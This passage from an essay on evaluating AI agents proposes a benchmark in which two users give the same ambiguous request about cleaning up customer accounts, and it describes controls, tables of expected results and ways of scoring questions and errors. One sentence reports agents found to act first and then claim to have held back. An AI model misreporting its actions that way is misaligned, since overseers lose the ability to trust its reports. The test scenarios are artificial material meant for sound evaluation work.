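Nearly all of these tests assume that each request has one correct meaning. Pu and colleagues state that they exclude requests with several valid interpretations, which is the kind Ana and Ben make. Li and colleagues gave agents different words for the same task, whereas a test of Ana and Ben's case needs to give agents the same words for different tasks.

The simulated user is another weak point, because it generally knows what it wants from the start. It may also be too easily satisfied. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. A simulated version of this user responded about as positively whether an agent delivered image files or only prompts for generating them.

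An agent can reach the correct end state without having worked out what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while at least two possibilities were still open. An agent that archives Ana's accounts only because it always archives accounts would pass in the same way.

Parts of a better test already exist. *APeB* (2026) keeps a shopping query and the list of products fixed but replaces the user's history with somebody else's. Models predicted the purchase much better with the real history, while a stranger's history was little better than none. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) simulates four months of each user's life, during which a preference changes at five points. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), one memory system had an outdated-stance rate of 51.4% because it kept retrieving relevant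 facts that had expired. Like SovereignPA-Bench, these tests vary people's preferences but don't vary what their words mean.

### Giving the same words to Ana and Ben

A test of intended meaning could send an agent the sentence "Clean up the old customer accounts" under several conditions, with the same tools each time and a fresh copy of the database. Its correct results would depend on who is asking and when. Suppose the company buys a competitor in July and copies the competitor's customers into its main system. By November Ana and her colleagues call the leftover originals "the old accounts", and she wants those archived. Four kinds of account are enough to tell the meanings apart:

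| Account | Ana in March | Ben in March | Ana in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular buyer closed it last week | Archive | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Nobody has used it for three years, but it is still open | Leave alone | Delete | Leave alone |
| A customer uses it every day | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| It is a leftover original from the competitor's system | Not there yet | Not there yet | Archive |

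The agent gets each person's history. Ana's contains two earlier clean-ups, including one in which she told the agent to restore an account that was only inactive. Ben's contains two clean-ups in which he had inactive accounts deleted. For November, Ana's history also includes ordinary messages in which she and her colleagues use "the old accounts" in the new sense. The new meaning applies because she is making a new request in November. It might not apply to an instruction that the agent stored in January.

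A developer also needs to run the November test in a control condition where the takeover never happened. The same amount of time passes and Ana sends as many messages, but she still means closed accounts. Without this control, an agent could pass by distrusting anything more than a few months old.

In the last condition, Ana and Ben each send the request with the same irrelevant history. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that swapping in a random user's history changes the subject matter as well as the preferences. If the irrelevant history were about travel bookings, an agent might do worse only because it knew less about customer accounts. So the history should be about customer accounts and as long as the real ones, but it should not reveal what either person means by "clean up" or "old". Since the agent can't tell which meaning applies, it should ask, because a guess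 will be wrong for at least one of them.

The irrelevant history could also mention that the user likes quick results. According to *Beyond Similarity* (2026), stored traits such as speed or risk tolerance can change an agent's settings for approvals and for undoing its actions. For example, an agent shouldn't delete accounts instead of archiving them just because the user likes short meetings.

Before testing any agent, the developer should have several people read each history and write down what they think the person wants. If they can't agree on what Ben means, his history contains too little information, and asking would be the right response there too. The simulated user should know the intended result and answer only what the agent asks, while the agent sees only the history. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) divides the information between agent and simulated user in much the same way.

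### What to score

A program should first check the end state by comparing every account in the database with the table, whatever the agent reports. Each possible mistake should also produce a different result. *HorizonBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests in which an agent that never found the relevant record made the same error as one that relied on an outdated preference. If the agent archives the closed accounts in November after the takeover, it has followed Ana's old meaning. If it deletes the inactive accounts, it has confused her with Ben or fallen back on a default.

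The developer can score the agent's questions with two measures from Ning and colleagues. Recall is the share of necessary questions that the agent asked, and precision is the share of its questions that were necessary. Suppose an agent asks what the words mean in both runs with the irrelevant history, and also in Ana's and Ben's March runs, where their histories already contain the answer. Its recall is 2 out of 2 and its precision is 2 out of 4. Asking Ben to confirm a permanent deletion shouldn't count against the agent, but asking him which accounts he means should.

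The developer should count irreversible errors separately, because an average can hide them. Permanently deleting an account the person wanted to keep should count as one, even if the agent apologises or asks a question afterwards. The developer should also check the order of events in the log, since Liu and colleagues found agents that acted first and then claimed to have held back.

Faulty agents would produce recognisable patterns:

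| Agent's habit | Ana in March | Ben in March | Ana after the takeover | Ana in November, no takeover | Irrelevant history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always archives closed accounts | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right for Ana only |
| Always deletes inactive accounts | Irreversible error | Right | Irreversible error | Irreversible error | Right for Ben only |
| Learns each person's meaning but never updates it | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right, after asking |
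| Ignores anything over six months old | Right | Right | Right | Needless question or a guess | Right, after asking |
| Always asks | Needless question | Needless question | Needless question | Needless question | Right, after asking |

If each of the six runs counted separately, the agent that always archives closed accounts would score 50% without understanding any of the users. Giving credit only when all six are correct is better, and Liu and colleagues score their pairs in the same way. The separate results are still worth keeping because they show what to repair. An agent that fails only after the takeover needs a better way to notice changes in usage, while one that confuses Ana with Ben may be mixing up their records.

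The developer should run every condition many times. An agent that wrongly deletes accounts in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of making no such mistake in 20 runs (0.95²⁰). The test set also needs many other requests, such as "Send the latest figures to my team" or "Write a short summary", because an agent could otherwise pass by learning this one sentence.

Real people would make the test more convincing. A company could find pairs of employees who use the same phrase differently and have each write down the result they want before an agent starts work on a copy of the data. Some employees will leave cases undecided, as Ana does with unpaid invoices. The agent should leave those accounts unchanged and ask about them.
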